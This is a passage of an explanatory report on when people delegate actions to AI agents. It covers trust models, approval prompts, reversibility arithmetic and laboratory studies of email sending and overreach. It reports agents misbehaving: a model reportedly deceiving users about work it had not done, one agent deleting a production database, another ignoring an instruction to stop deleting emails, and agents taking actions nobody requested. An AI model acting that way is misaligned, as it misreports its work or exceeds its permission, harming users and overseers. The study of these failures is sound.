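# When people let AI assistants act for them: evidence on trust, usefulness and recovery from errors

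## What it means to hand an action to an AI assistant

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software or in the world, in addition to giving answers. A chatbot can tell a student how to phrase an email to a professor, while an agent with access to the student's mailbox can also send it. Ortutay (2026) makes the same distinction in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explaining that an agent can in theory read a coworker's message, work out what its owner would want to say and send the reply.

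In one of the five tasks that *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) gave to university students, the student needs to email a professor to clarify something, and the assistant has the meeting notes and project files. The assistant can draft the email and leave the student to send it, draft it and send it once the student approves, or write it and send it at once. The text may be identical in all three cases, but they differ in who decides to send the email and whether the student has read it by then.

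Delegation means letting an agent carry out an action in one's name, with or without approving each step. A student who reads and approves a draft message before the agent sends it has delegated the sending, and so has a student who never sees the draft. An approval prompt is a pause in which the agent shows an action and waits for consent. The French AI company Mistral uses these prompts broadly in its agent Work, which, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, stops before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Some agents also have an auto-approve setting, which lets them act without these pauses.

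An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects with little trouble or expense. Renaming a file is reversible, but sending the email is not, because the professor will still remember the first message after a correction. Error recovery means noticing an agent's mistake, undoing or correcting it, and making up for any loss. If the agent sent the email without showing it to the student, the student may not learn of a wrong date until the professor replies. Recourse is a user's means of making someone else put a wrong outcome right, such as a refund, a complaint or a court claim. The student has practically none, while a shopper whose agent orders the wrong television may have a good deal, depending on the shop and the payment provider.

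### Assistants people choose and bots they run into

The student picked the assistant, connected the mailbox and set the task, whereas a customer who opens the chat window on a shop's website has done none of this. The shop chose the bot and decided which requests it can grant, and the customer uses it because they have to go through it to reach the staff.

One refund can involve both an agent acting for the customer and an agent acting for the shop. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a personal agent that notices a $300 price cut on a television its owner bought a few weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. At the shop, another agent may well handle the request. On 22 July 2026, OpenAI introduced Presence, a product for companies that want agents in customer service and internal work (OpenAI,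 2026). These agents resolve issues, take "approved actions" and escalate, which means transferring a conversation from an AI system to a human worker. Presumably the company approves the actions, since the customer can't set the agent's limits.

A shopper who gladly lets her own agent ask for the $300 may still resent having to argue about it with the shop's bot. Her agent is supposed to get her the money, while the bot is supposed to apply the shop's policy and may be working as the shop intends when it turns her down quickly and politely. She can do without her own agent by writing the request herself, but to avoid the bot she has to wait for a person, if the shop lets her reach one. Her continued use of the bot is therefore weak evidence that she wanted it. When something goes wrong, she can disconnect her own agent and check her own mailbox, but only the shop can correct its records.

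In a study reviewed by Pochampally and colleagues, Adam and colleagues found that people feel more in control and more satisfied when they start the delegation themselves. When the system starts it, people may respond with reactance, the urge to push back against a loss of freedom. This evidence is about who starts a task, which is not quite the same as who chose the assistant. OpenAI advertises its personal agents as finding ways to help before their owners ask, so a person can choose an agent and still face an action she never requested.

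An agent that people choose for themselves may not act entirely in their interest, either. Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta plans to fund Muse, its free personal agent, by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). That gives Meta an interest in purchases that some users would be better off without. The two situations differ in who gives the instructions and who can end the arrangement, but this difference does not guarantee that a chosen agent will put its user's interests first.

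### Trust, and whether the agent deserves it

Trust is a person's readiness to rely on an agent when they could lose something if it makes a mistake. Pochampally and colleagues use a well-known model by Mayer and colleagues, which splits trust into beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity. Beliefs about an agent's ability and integrity can differ. The student may think the assistant writes excellent emails but doubt that it will do only what it is allowed to do. One result is what Pochampally and colleagues call delegation regret, which is being sorry that an agent acted without clear permission even though it did the task well.

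These are all facts about the user. Trustworthiness is how far the agent, and the people who run it, deserve the user's reliance. Newsroom America reported that OpenAI scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, in part because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Many people might have been content with it, because when an agent reports that a job is finished, the user sees much the same message whether or not the agent did the job, at least until something fails to arrive.

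Acceptance means using an agent for a task and continuing to use it. Telling a pollster that one would use an agent shows only stated willingness, which takes much less commitment. Acceptance alone does not show that a deployment is safe. *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026) mentions two people who had accepted their agents before one agent deleted a company's production database with all its backups and the other began mass-deleting its owner's emails, although she had told it to stop.

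The goal is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the agent is on the task at hand. If an agent gets 99 of 100 calendar entries right but only 80 of 100 insurance forms, a user with calibrated trust would leave the calendar to it and check every form. A single opinion of the agent would be wrong about one task or the other. Long before these products existed, Parasuraman and colleagues similarly argued that the right degree of automation depends on the particular function, not on the system as a whole.

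Well-calibrated trust in an AI agent can mean refusing to let it act. In November 2026 TechCrunch reported that more banks were telling customers who use AI agents that they would have to bear their own losses, even if they were hacked. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) links to the report in a discussion of why so few people shop this way. A customer of such a bank is sensible to keep her card away from an agent, even one that is very good at shopping, because using it would save her a few minutes per purchase but leave her to bear the whole of a rare large loss.

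Better recourse could change her answer even if the agent stayed the same. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises protections on purchases that Muse makes through Link, a digital wallet from the payment company Stripe, including free cover for lost or damaged items, no-fee returns and, on eligible purchases, a return guarantee. These would help if a television arrived broken, and probably if it was the wrong one. Meta does not list theft through a hacked agent among the protections.

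Unjustified reliance is easy to find among programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The 93% is weak evidence by itself, because most of the requests may have been harmless. A survey of 203 users of coding agents, summarised in CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026), provides stronger evidence. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

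Those answers are self-reports and don't measure harm. But a programmer can't tell from clean code which commands the agent ran to produce it, or which files it read outside the project. A programmer who approves a command without reading it has no particular reason to think it safe, even if it turns out to be harmless. Telling people to be careful may not be enough. In another study that Pochampally and colleagues review, Virk and Liu found that non-programmers frequently missed critical flaws in AI-generated code analyses even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

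### What people can use in December 2026

Coding agents write, change and run software, often on the programmer's own computer. Their defaults differ, so two programmers who never change the settings may have handed over different actions. Claude Code asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users can instead confine it to a sandbox, a closed-off area where its tools can do little damage, or switch off every prompt, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. In March 2026 Anthropic described an intermediate option, auto mode, in which classifiers (automatic systems that judge whether an action is acceptable) handle much of the approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is less restrictive by default. According to OpenAI's *权限* (the Chinese edition of its page on permissions), Codex in its ask-for-approval mode edits files in its workspace and runs routine commands freely, and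 asks before it uses the internet or goes beyond the workspace.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent from late 2025 that runs on its owner's machine. It can execute commands, browse the web, read and write files, and send messages by email, WhatsApp or Telegram. The students in Pochampally and colleagues' study used it with a test mailbox and a few prepared folders, and it sometimes wrote files or sent emails without warning.

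Meta launched its AI agent Muse on 8 September 2026, for adults in the United States. Muse has its own computer in the cloud and keeps working after its owner closes the app. It can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate, and it checks with the owner before "sensitive actions like sending an email or making a purchase". Meta did not specify in its launch text whether an offer made in a negotiation counts as sensitive. A separate system, Sentinel, controls Muse's access to the internet and to connected services. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), when Muse suggests an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the owner for approval. Owners can let Muse read their email but not send any, and they can view a full record of what it has done and plans to do.

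OpenAI followed on 29 September with dots, always-on agents in ChatGPT that also work from cloud computers. It first offered them to subscribers of two of its more expensive plans, Pro and Business Premium, then extended them to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what a dot may do on its own and can pause it at any time. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* that when a dot has no task and is looking for ways to help, its connections to the owner's apps are read-only, so it cannot send messages or change anything. At other times, an action that could affect the user's accounts or share information must first pass a check called auto-review.

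Auto-review is an automatic check, not a request for the owner's approval, so an action can presumably pass it before the owner has seen anything. Agents do ask owners in some cases. One early tester's dot found that he had forgotten to bill a publication, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because the agents "can still make mistakes".

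Company service agents, such as those that businesses build with Presence, have no comparable list of defaults. Each company decides whether its agent may, for example, change an address or pay a refund on its own. Customers usually learn an agent's limits when they ask for something it isn't allowed to do.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can set out when delegation is worth the risk, given how likely a mistake is, how much harm it would do and whether anyone can undo it, but it can't show that people decide this way. Laboratory experiments come closer to showing how people decide, because researchers can change one thing, such as whether the agent asks first, and see how people respond. But the stakes are rarely real. Pochampally and colleagues gave their students invented documents and a test email account, which was ethically right but left the students with little of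 their own to lose.

Trials in working companies involve real customers with real problems. If a company randomly assigns customers to a bot or to human staff, any systematic difference in outcomes comes from the assignment rather than from differences between customers who like bots and those who don't. These trials are the best evidence on company bots, but they are much weaker evidence on personal agents because nobody in them chose an assistant.

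Surveys include people who have never tried an agent, and their results can look very different from records of what people did. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) reports that, before Black Friday 2026, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping that weekend, yet agents placed only about $20 million of orders through Stripe, according to Landymore. These figures are not directly comparable, because asking a chatbot for gift ideas counts as using AI, and Stripe's figures cover only the payments it handles. Usage records also don't show whether people were wise to rely on an agent, which can only be judged by comparing the agent's work with what the user asked for.

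Case reports can show that a failure is possible, how it happened and who bore the loss. Even a large collection of them cannot establish a failure rate, because people rarely report the tasks an agent completed correctly.

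## Theory: when delegating is worth the risk

Whether to let an agent act depends on how much effort it saves, how often it goes wrong and how serious its mistakes are. Most of the theory on this question is older than AI agents. Management researchers wrote part of it about colleagues and bosses, and engineers wrote much of the rest about autopilots and industrial controllers, so some of it needs adapting before it applies to an assistant with access to someone's email.

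### Trusting a person and trusting a machine

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one expects to do something important, whether or not one can monitor that party. Trust depends on beliefs about the other party's ability in the domain at hand, benevolence (wanting to do the trusting person good, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that the trusting person finds acceptable). People also differ in their general propensity to trust. Predictability alone does not create trust. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so keep bad news to themselves.

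Mayer and colleagues' model separates trust from perceived risk, which is the gains and losses a person sees in a situation, leaving aside their beliefs about the other party. In the model, people take a risk if their trust is greater than the perceived risk. The same trust in an agent may therefore be enough for a calendar entry but not for a bank transfer. A refund guarantee lowers the perceived risk without changing trust in the agent. The model has no common scale for trust and risk, so it predicts whether a change makes delegation more or less likely, but not how much trust a person needs before handing over a task.

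They also warn that strong controls can keep trust from developing, because people credit the controls for good behaviour. Approval prompts may have this effect. A user who has approved every email for six months knows that the agent writes good emails, but has seen little of what it would do without the prompts.

In *Trust in automation* (2004), the engineers Lee and See applied these ideas to machines. Ability becomes performance, meaning what the automation does and how reliably. Integrity becomes process, meaning how the automation works and whether its methods suit the situation. Benevolence becomes purpose, meaning why the designers built it. Lee and See write that automation has no intentions of its own but embodies those of its designers. If a personal agent earns its maker a commission on each purchase, those intentions presumably include earning the commission.

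Lee and See treat trust as an attitude that influences what people intend to do, and they list other influences that can outweigh it. Low use of agents therefore does not prove low trust. A user may trust an agent and still do the job herself because setting it up would take longer, or because she is confident she would do it better.

The two models differ on how trust begins. Mayer and colleagues propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two sides get to know each other. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which trust in automation developed in nearly the opposite order. Operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose started with high faith in it, and their judgments of its dependability and predictability became important later. This pattern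 seems to fit AI agents better, since people usually first learn about them from a launch announcement and a list of promised uses. If so, early trust in an agent depends mostly on what its maker has told the user, and there is no particular reason for it to match the agent's reliability.

Experience could correct it, but experience is hard to get without delegating. As Lee and See point out, an operator can watch how well a system gathers information without relying on it, but can see how well a system carries out actions only by letting it act. A small initial difference in trust can therefore grow. One person delegates a task, sees that it went well and delegates more, while a slightly warier person doesn't delegate and never finds out how well it would have gone.

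### Which parts of a task to hand over

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide a system's functions into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying out the action. They propose that designers decide how far to automate each function by considering first the effects on the people involved, such as changes in workload, complacency and loss of skills, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

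For the $300 television refund, an agent could watch the price and read the shop's policy without supervision, since a mistake would do almost no harm until someone acted on it. The owner could still decide whether to file a claim. OpenAI's dots follow this pattern when they use read-only access to their owners' apps to look for ways to help. The model is advice, not a prediction about users, but it implies that most agents need more than a single switch between "ask me" and "don't ask me".

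People may not use an agent, even one with sensible limits, if it does little that they need. Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared two beliefs that might explain why people adopt a new system. Perceived usefulness is how strongly a person believes the system would improve her performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how strongly she believes that using it would take no effort. In both of the paper's studies, usefulness had a significantly stronger correlation with use than ease of use did. The correlation for ease of use was 0.45 with current use in one study and 0.59 with future use in the other. Davis also found signs that ease of use matters mainly because it makes a system seem more useful. If the same is true of agents, a proven benefit should increase acceptance more than a friendlier interface.

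*Technology Acceptance Model*, a later account of the theory, reports that the evidence for the original model came from self-reported use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* tested a revised version and added a measure of actual use, for an email system. A bigger problem here is that the model's two beliefs leave out harm. A worker can judge an ordinary email program by whether it helps her, because it does not write to her clients on its own initiative. With an agent, she also has to consider how it might harm her.

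### Does risk put people off?

In *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, Lubars and Tan (2019) proposed that people's wish to delegate a task to AI depends on their motivation to do it themselves, its difficulty, its risk and their trust in the AI. They expected people to delegate tasks they found difficult and to keep tasks they cared about.

To test this, they collected 100 tasks, from diagnosing flu to breaking up with a romantic partner, and paid US workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to rate one task each. About half of the 992 usable answers were about tasks respondents would do themselves, and the rest were about tasks they would give to someone else, such as a doctor. Respondents could choose no AI, an AI that assists a human, an AI that leads with human help, or full automation. They most often chose an AI that assists a human. None of the tasks had an average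 preference for full automation.

Belief in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to others. Belief that the AI would protect the respondent's interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. The results for difficulty mostly contradicted the prediction, since people were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skill or creativity. The need for an explanation had no significant correlation with delegation, which does not fit the common view that people will accept AI once it can explain itself.

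Lubars and Tan found no significant link between risk and people's willingness to delegate after correcting for the number of tests they ran. This conflicts with the model of Mayer and colleagues, in which trust has to exceed perceived risk before people delegate. A laboratory study by Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), *Delegating or Doing?*, also found no sign that students avoided delegating the riskier operations.

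The survey's evidence against risk as a deterrent to delegation is weaker than it looks. Its respondents had nothing at stake, and for the question about impact they rated how bad a failure would be regardless of who failed. A wrong cancer diagnosis, for example, is just as harmful from a doctor as from an AI. The extra risk of using the agent is what should deter delegation, and the survey did not measure it. Lubars and Tan also did not test how the factors combine, so they could have missed a pattern in which high stakes deter only people with moderate trust.

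Saying that you trust an AI to complete a task reliably is close to saying that you would delegate the task, so some correlation between the two answers is almost guaranteed. Even a correlation of 0.59 leaves about two thirds of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest probably reflects differences between people, who agreed very little about their own tasks. Cleaning the house and the breakup were among the tasks they disagreed about most.

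### Acting, asking or doing nothing

An assistant that offers help unasked must also decide when to step in. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out a rule for this decision, using a Microsoft research system called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it opened her calendar and filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

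The rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value for the user. Call the probability that she wants the action g. The expected value of acting is then

g × (value of acting when she wants it) + (1 − g) × (value of acting when she does not),

and the values of asking and of doing nothing have the same form.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants the action and 0.2 if she doesn't, and that doing nothing is worth 0.4 if she wants the action and 1 if she doesn't. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases, because it takes her a moment to answer. If g is the probability that she wants the action, the expected value is 0.2 + 0.8g for acting and 1 − 0.6g for doing nothing. The assistant should therefore do nothing when g is below a third, ask when g is between a third and three quarters, and act without asking when g is above three quarters.

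Now suppose that the action is sending an email that can't be recalled, and that sending it against her wishes is worth −3 instead of 0.2. The assistant should now ask whenever it is between one third and 95% sure that she wants the email sent. The lower threshold hasn't changed, because doing nothing and asking have the same values as before. This is a fairly strong argument for approval prompts on irreversible actions, but it doesn't support prompts on every action. With the original numbers, if interruptions annoyed her so much that asking was worth only 0.6, the assistant should never ask, because either acting or doing nothing would always be better.

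Horvitz expected these thresholds to change with the situation. The assistant should be surer before it acts when the user is concentrating on something else, because an unwanted action then does more damage, and it should act more readily when she is in a hurry, because missing a chance to help then does more harm. LookOut's users could also set the two thresholds, much as users of current agents choose which actions need approval.

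One of the paper's 12 design principles is to prefer doing less but doing it correctly, which reduces the need for "costly undoing or backtracking". When LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user. An agent that leaves a draft in the outbox does something similar.

The probability in this rule is about what the user wants, not whether the assistant will do the job well, which is often the bigger doubt with today's agents. An agent explicitly told to book a flight home on Friday may still book the wrong Friday.

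### A worked example

The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. Doing a certain task yourself takes 20 minutes. Delegating it takes 3 minutes of instructions, and the agent succeeds with probability p. Someone can undo a share q of its mistakes, at a cost of 30 minutes each. Each of the others costs 600 minutes, or ten hours, of your time or its equivalent in money. The expected cost of delegating, in minutes, is

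3 + (1 − p)[q × 30 + (1 − q) × 600].

| Success rate (p) | Cost if 90% of mistakes are reversible | Cost if 20% are reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20.4 minutes | 100.2 minutes |
| 95% | 7.35 minutes | 27.3 minutes |
| 99% | 3.87 minutes | 7.86 minutes |

If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, delegating saves almost 13 minutes when people can undo most mistakes (q = 0.9) and wastes more than 7 when they cannot (q = 0.2). Delegating starts to save time at the success rate where the formula equals 20, which is about 80% when q is 0.9 and 96.5% when q is 0.2.

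An undo function can therefore save as much time as a much more reliable agent. Raising q from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the time lost to mistakes from 27.3 minutes to 7.35. To get the same saving from reliability alone, the developer would have to raise the success rate from 95% to about 99.1%, eliminating more than four fifths of the mistakes. With a 95% success rate, delegation breaks even once people can reverse about 46% of the mistakes.

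Recourse helps differently, by reducing the user's loss from irreversible mistakes. If a refund halved that loss from 600 minutes to 300, the expected time lost by delegating at p = 0.95 and q = 0.2 would fall to 15.3 minutes, and delegating would be worthwhile. The mistake would still be irreversible, but the shop or the payment company would bear half the loss.

Another remedy is a preview, in which the agent shows you the action before carrying it out. Suppose you spend 2 minutes checking it and catch a share c of the mistakes, reversible or not. If caught mistakes add nothing, the expected total at q = 0.2 is 5 + (1 − c) × 24.3 minutes, which falls below 20 when c exceeds about 38%. If you have to do the whole task yourself after each mistake you catch, the threshold rises to about 40%. So delegating can be worthwhile even if you check fairly carelessly. But if you approve without looking,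 as many programmers report doing, you catch nothing and the expected total is again 27.3 minutes.

The same preview is much less worthwhile when mistakes are easy to undo. At q = 0.9, you would have to catch 46% of mistakes to make up for the 2 minutes it takes. At q = 0.2, catching about 8% is enough, although delegating doesn't beat doing the task yourself until you catch 38%.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

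The user doesn't know p. She could try to learn it from experience, but how much she needs depends heavily on the threshold. If the tasks are equally hard and the failures independent, 14 successes in a row are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is above 80%. She would need 85 in a row to conclude that it is above 96.5%. Few people will run 85 trials of a task when each failure can lose them ten hours. Previews make learning from experience safer, because she can see what the agent is about to do and stop it.

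Lee and See call how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability its resolution. A user with poor resolution trusts a 95% agent and a 98% agent about equally, even though at q = 0.2 they fall on opposite sides of the line. Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes to help by showing users how well a model does on the type of task they are about to delegate. Gu sorted prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, into 30 types and calculated how often each model won on each type. This is better than one overall ranking, but a win rate isn't an estimate of p. A model may win a vote only because the other answer was worse, and none of these single-turn exchanges involved sending or buying anything.

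The example also assumes that the user never makes mistakes herself, which makes delegation look worse than it is. If she makes equally serious mistakes on just 1.5% of her attempts, her expected time rises from 20 minutes to 27.3, and delegation breaks even at q = 0.2 after all. Using averages can make delegation look better than it is. At p = 0.95 and q = 0.2, she has a one in 25 chance of losing ten hours. In the formula, this is equivalent to a certain loss of 24 minutes, which many sensible people would prefer.

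Some people don't want to give up control, and they can regret delegating a task even when it succeeds. Some tasks also take time that people don't mind spending. In the survey by Lubars and Tan, people were less willing to delegate reading a bedtime story to their child than scheduling an important business meeting, although they rated the meeting as riskier. Parents may like reading to their children, which would explain the difference, though each average comes from only about five answers.

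Doubts about whose interests the agent serves don't fit into p either. If an agent buys a working television from a shop that pays the agent's developer a commission, the purchase counts as a success even if the same set was cheaper elsewhere. At p = 0.95 and q = 0.9, delegating saves the user just under 13 minutes, so overpaying by more than that time is worth to her would cancel the benefit with no recorded error. Mayer and colleagues would call this a lack of benevolence, and a higher success rate would not fix it.

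When a company uses a bot to handle complaints, the company saves staff time, but the customer may bear much of the loss from a wrong refusal. The bot can therefore be worthwhile for the company at a success rate far too low for the customer. In researchers' models, the customer's own choice between bot and human depends largely on expected waiting time.

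## Laboratory studies of people using agents that act

Horvitz's rule implies that an assistant should ask more often before actions that can't be undone. Results from two 2026 laboratory studies seem to conflict on whether users want this. Students at one university strongly wanted a say before an agent sent an email, but students elsewhere handed deletions to an assistant as readily as searches.

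### An email sent without a preview

Pochampally and colleagues recruited 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech. All of them had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. In a session of about 45 minutes, each student gave the agent five jobs: finding a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, drafting and sending the email to the professor, comparing three internship offers, planning a two-day schedule, and checking which file was the final version of an assignment and whether anything was missing. After each job the student rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales. The averages were:

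| Task | Success | Trust | Wish for approval | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Draft and send an email | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Participants wanted to give approval significantly more for the email than for any other task. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with every other task except the schedule. Their wish to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks.

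Pochampally and colleagues classed the email as a moderate-stakes task and the submission check as a high-stakes one, since a student who hands in the wrong version loses marks. Yet the wish for approval scored lowest for the submission check. They conclude that high stakes alone don't make people want to approve an action, and that people probably react to actions that are both irreversible and visible to others.

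The comparison is less informative than it looks because the agent only named a file and left the rest, including any submission, to the student, who therefore had nothing to approve. The email was the only one of the five jobs in which the agent acted outside the student's own folders. The ratings are good evidence that people treat advice and action differently, but they provide little evidence about which actions worry people most.

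The agent also did worst on the email, so part of the fall in trust may be disappointment with its work. Every student did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so the novelty of seeing an agent act may also have contributed. Neither possibility easily explains an approval score of 4.65. When the researchers asked what was most confusing or risky about the email task, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking.

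### Delegation regret

Most of the students thought the email itself was adequate or good. One wrote that sending it without a check might be risky, but that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Pochampally and colleagues distinguish this delegation regret, which involves neither an error nor confusion, from two problems that automation researchers already knew about. In a trust violation, the system gets something wrong. In an automation surprise, a term from research on aircraft cockpits, the operator can't work out what the system did or why.

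One student had told OpenClaw to send an email once it was written, but still thought that "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions" before a person had reviewed them, because the student might have wanted to add or leave out some context. The agent literally had permission, but the student gave it before the email existed and had no chance to approve the final text. An instruction at the start of a task is therefore a poor substitute for reviewing the finished text.

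This case also limits what we can conclude from Adam and colleagues' earlier finding that people feel more in control when they start a delegation themselves. All 20 students were asked to have an email drafted and sent, so in a sense they had all started the delegation, but they still objected to the way it ended. Starting a delegation may help, but it doesn't replace letting people make a decision at the last step.

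Eight of the 20 students had a similar but milder reaction to the schedule. They were surprised that OpenClaw had saved a file in their folder, although the schedule was useful and anyone could have deleted the file. A notice that the agent had created the file might have been enough for them, but they wanted a preview of the email.

The evidence for delegation regret is limited. The researchers inferred regret from written comments and success ratings, without asking the students whether they regretted anything. They also do not say how many students both rated the email highly and objected to it being sent. It is unclear whether regret makes people stop delegating. No student ruled out using the tool, though nine would use it only for low-risk personal tasks. The most common request, made by 15 of the 20 students, was for better previews.

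### Deletion in a content system

Dizon and colleagues logged what 73 undergraduates did as they worked through 16 short tasks in a content management system, software for running a website. The tasks included editing a profile, deleting a post and creating a user account. One group of 23 had only the ordinary menus and forms. A second group of 25 could also type requests to an AI assistant that could carry out the tasks. A third group, also of 25, had the same assistant and were told to rely on it as much as possible.

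The researchers expected students to use the assistant less for riskier operations. The average number of messages per task was 0.39 for reading, 0.39 for deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and the differences were not significant (p = 0.086). On average, students also used the assistant more for deleting than for updating, even though deleting is riskier.

Differences between students were much larger, accounting for about half of the variation in the number of messages. Even in the group told to rely on the assistant, some students used it for many tasks and others rarely or never.

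The assistant reduced effort but did not measurably save time. Students told to rely on it clicked 5.7 times per task, compared with 10.0 for those without an assistant. They took 46.6 seconds per task, compared with 48.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These times include writing the request, waiting for the answer and checking the result. There is very little time to save on a task that takes under a minute by hand. The OpenClaw students mostly agreed that such an agent could save them time on realistic tasks, rating this statement 4.30 out of 5. They may be right about longer tasks, but the agent could have seemed faster partly because it left them less to do.

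### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the researchers measuring different things. The OpenClaw ratings show whether students wanted the agent to pause for approval, while the content-system logs show how often students typed to the assistant. Someone who delegates every email but wants to read each one before it is sent would score high on both measures.

The number of messages is a rough measure even of delegation. A student who asks the assistant three questions about a post and then deletes it by hand sends more messages than one who types a single request to delete it. The system also opened the page showing the change after each successful request, so a student could check every deletion without sending another message. Dizon and colleagues call their result on the type of operation inconclusive.

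The deletions also gave students little reason to hesitate, because the website existed only for the experiment and the task list told them what to delete. The students knew that the email to the professor went to a test account, but it is easier to imagine embarrassing yourself in front of a professor than to worry about a record on a practice website. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people would object even more strongly if the emails were real, which would make their figures low estimates. That is plausible for the discomfort but less so for the wish to approve emails before they are sent, because students could ask for this safeguard in a questionnaire without having to answer a prompt for every email.

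Neither sample is large. Only 50 of Dizon and colleagues' students had an assistant, and a p-value of 0.086 does not show that the type of operation makes no difference. With 20 students, Pochampally and colleagues could detect only fairly large differences between tasks. Their email task also differed from the others in several ways whose effects cannot be separated: the email could not be unsent, someone else would read it, it went out in the student's name, and the agent did the task less well.

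### Adults supervising a simulated day

A larger experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), recruited 113 US adults from outside the software industry rather than students. They supervised a scripted assistant through an imaginary day of email, errands and travel, and the experiment recorded their decisions about individual actions. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 went beyond what the user had requested, which Yan calls overreach.

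One group had to allow or deny every action. In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and sent the rest to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Combining these two groups gives 78 people who decided on the same seven actions:

| Action nobody had asked for | Share who approved it |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 86% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 44% |
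| Read private messages | 40% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 38% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 36% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 36% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 26% |

People were most reluctant to approve the public post, even though the user could take it down later. They approved the permanent deletion about as often as a small purchase. This weakly suggests that visibility to others matters more than irreversibility. The gap between the post and the deletion is only eight people out of 78, and almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, which also reached an outsider. Perhaps people care about who sees the action, since airport staff are unlikely to think less of a passenger who confirms a flight. The call was also more obviously useful than the post.

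The gap between requested and unrequested actions was much wider. People who saw every prompt approved 94% of the requested actions but only 40% of the unrequested ones. The requested actions included sending messages, deleting a duplicate file and paying $35 for a ride to the airport. This supports the idea behind delegation regret, that permission matters to people separately from the kind of action. However, the requested actions were also generally more useful and less intrusive, which may explain part of the gap.

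Still, 40% is a high approval rate for actions nobody had requested. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether the assistant should take each of several kinds of action automatically, only after asking, or never. Some of them later faced prompts for actions they had said it should never take. Yan counted 56 such prompts in a third group, and participants approved 24. They may have changed their minds for good reasons, but this makes it risky to predict what people will do from a questionnaire score like 4.65.

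Each of the 35 people in that third group had written their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which put off most decisions until the prompt appeared, and then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about. As a result, they blocked only 40% of all overreach, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. Yan had added some people to the rule-writing group after the random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

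It is not clear why people who wrote rules were more lenient. They may have felt that writing the rules was the part that needed care. They reported feeling no less in control than the other groups, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how lenient they were with the assistant. No participant's real money or data was at risk, and people might be stricter with their own bank accounts.

### Reviewing the plan before it runs

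An agent can also show its whole plan at the start, which interrupts the user less than a prompt for every action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 adults from Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. The participants used an agent built on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, for six simulated tasks: exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill, booking a television repair, setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan.

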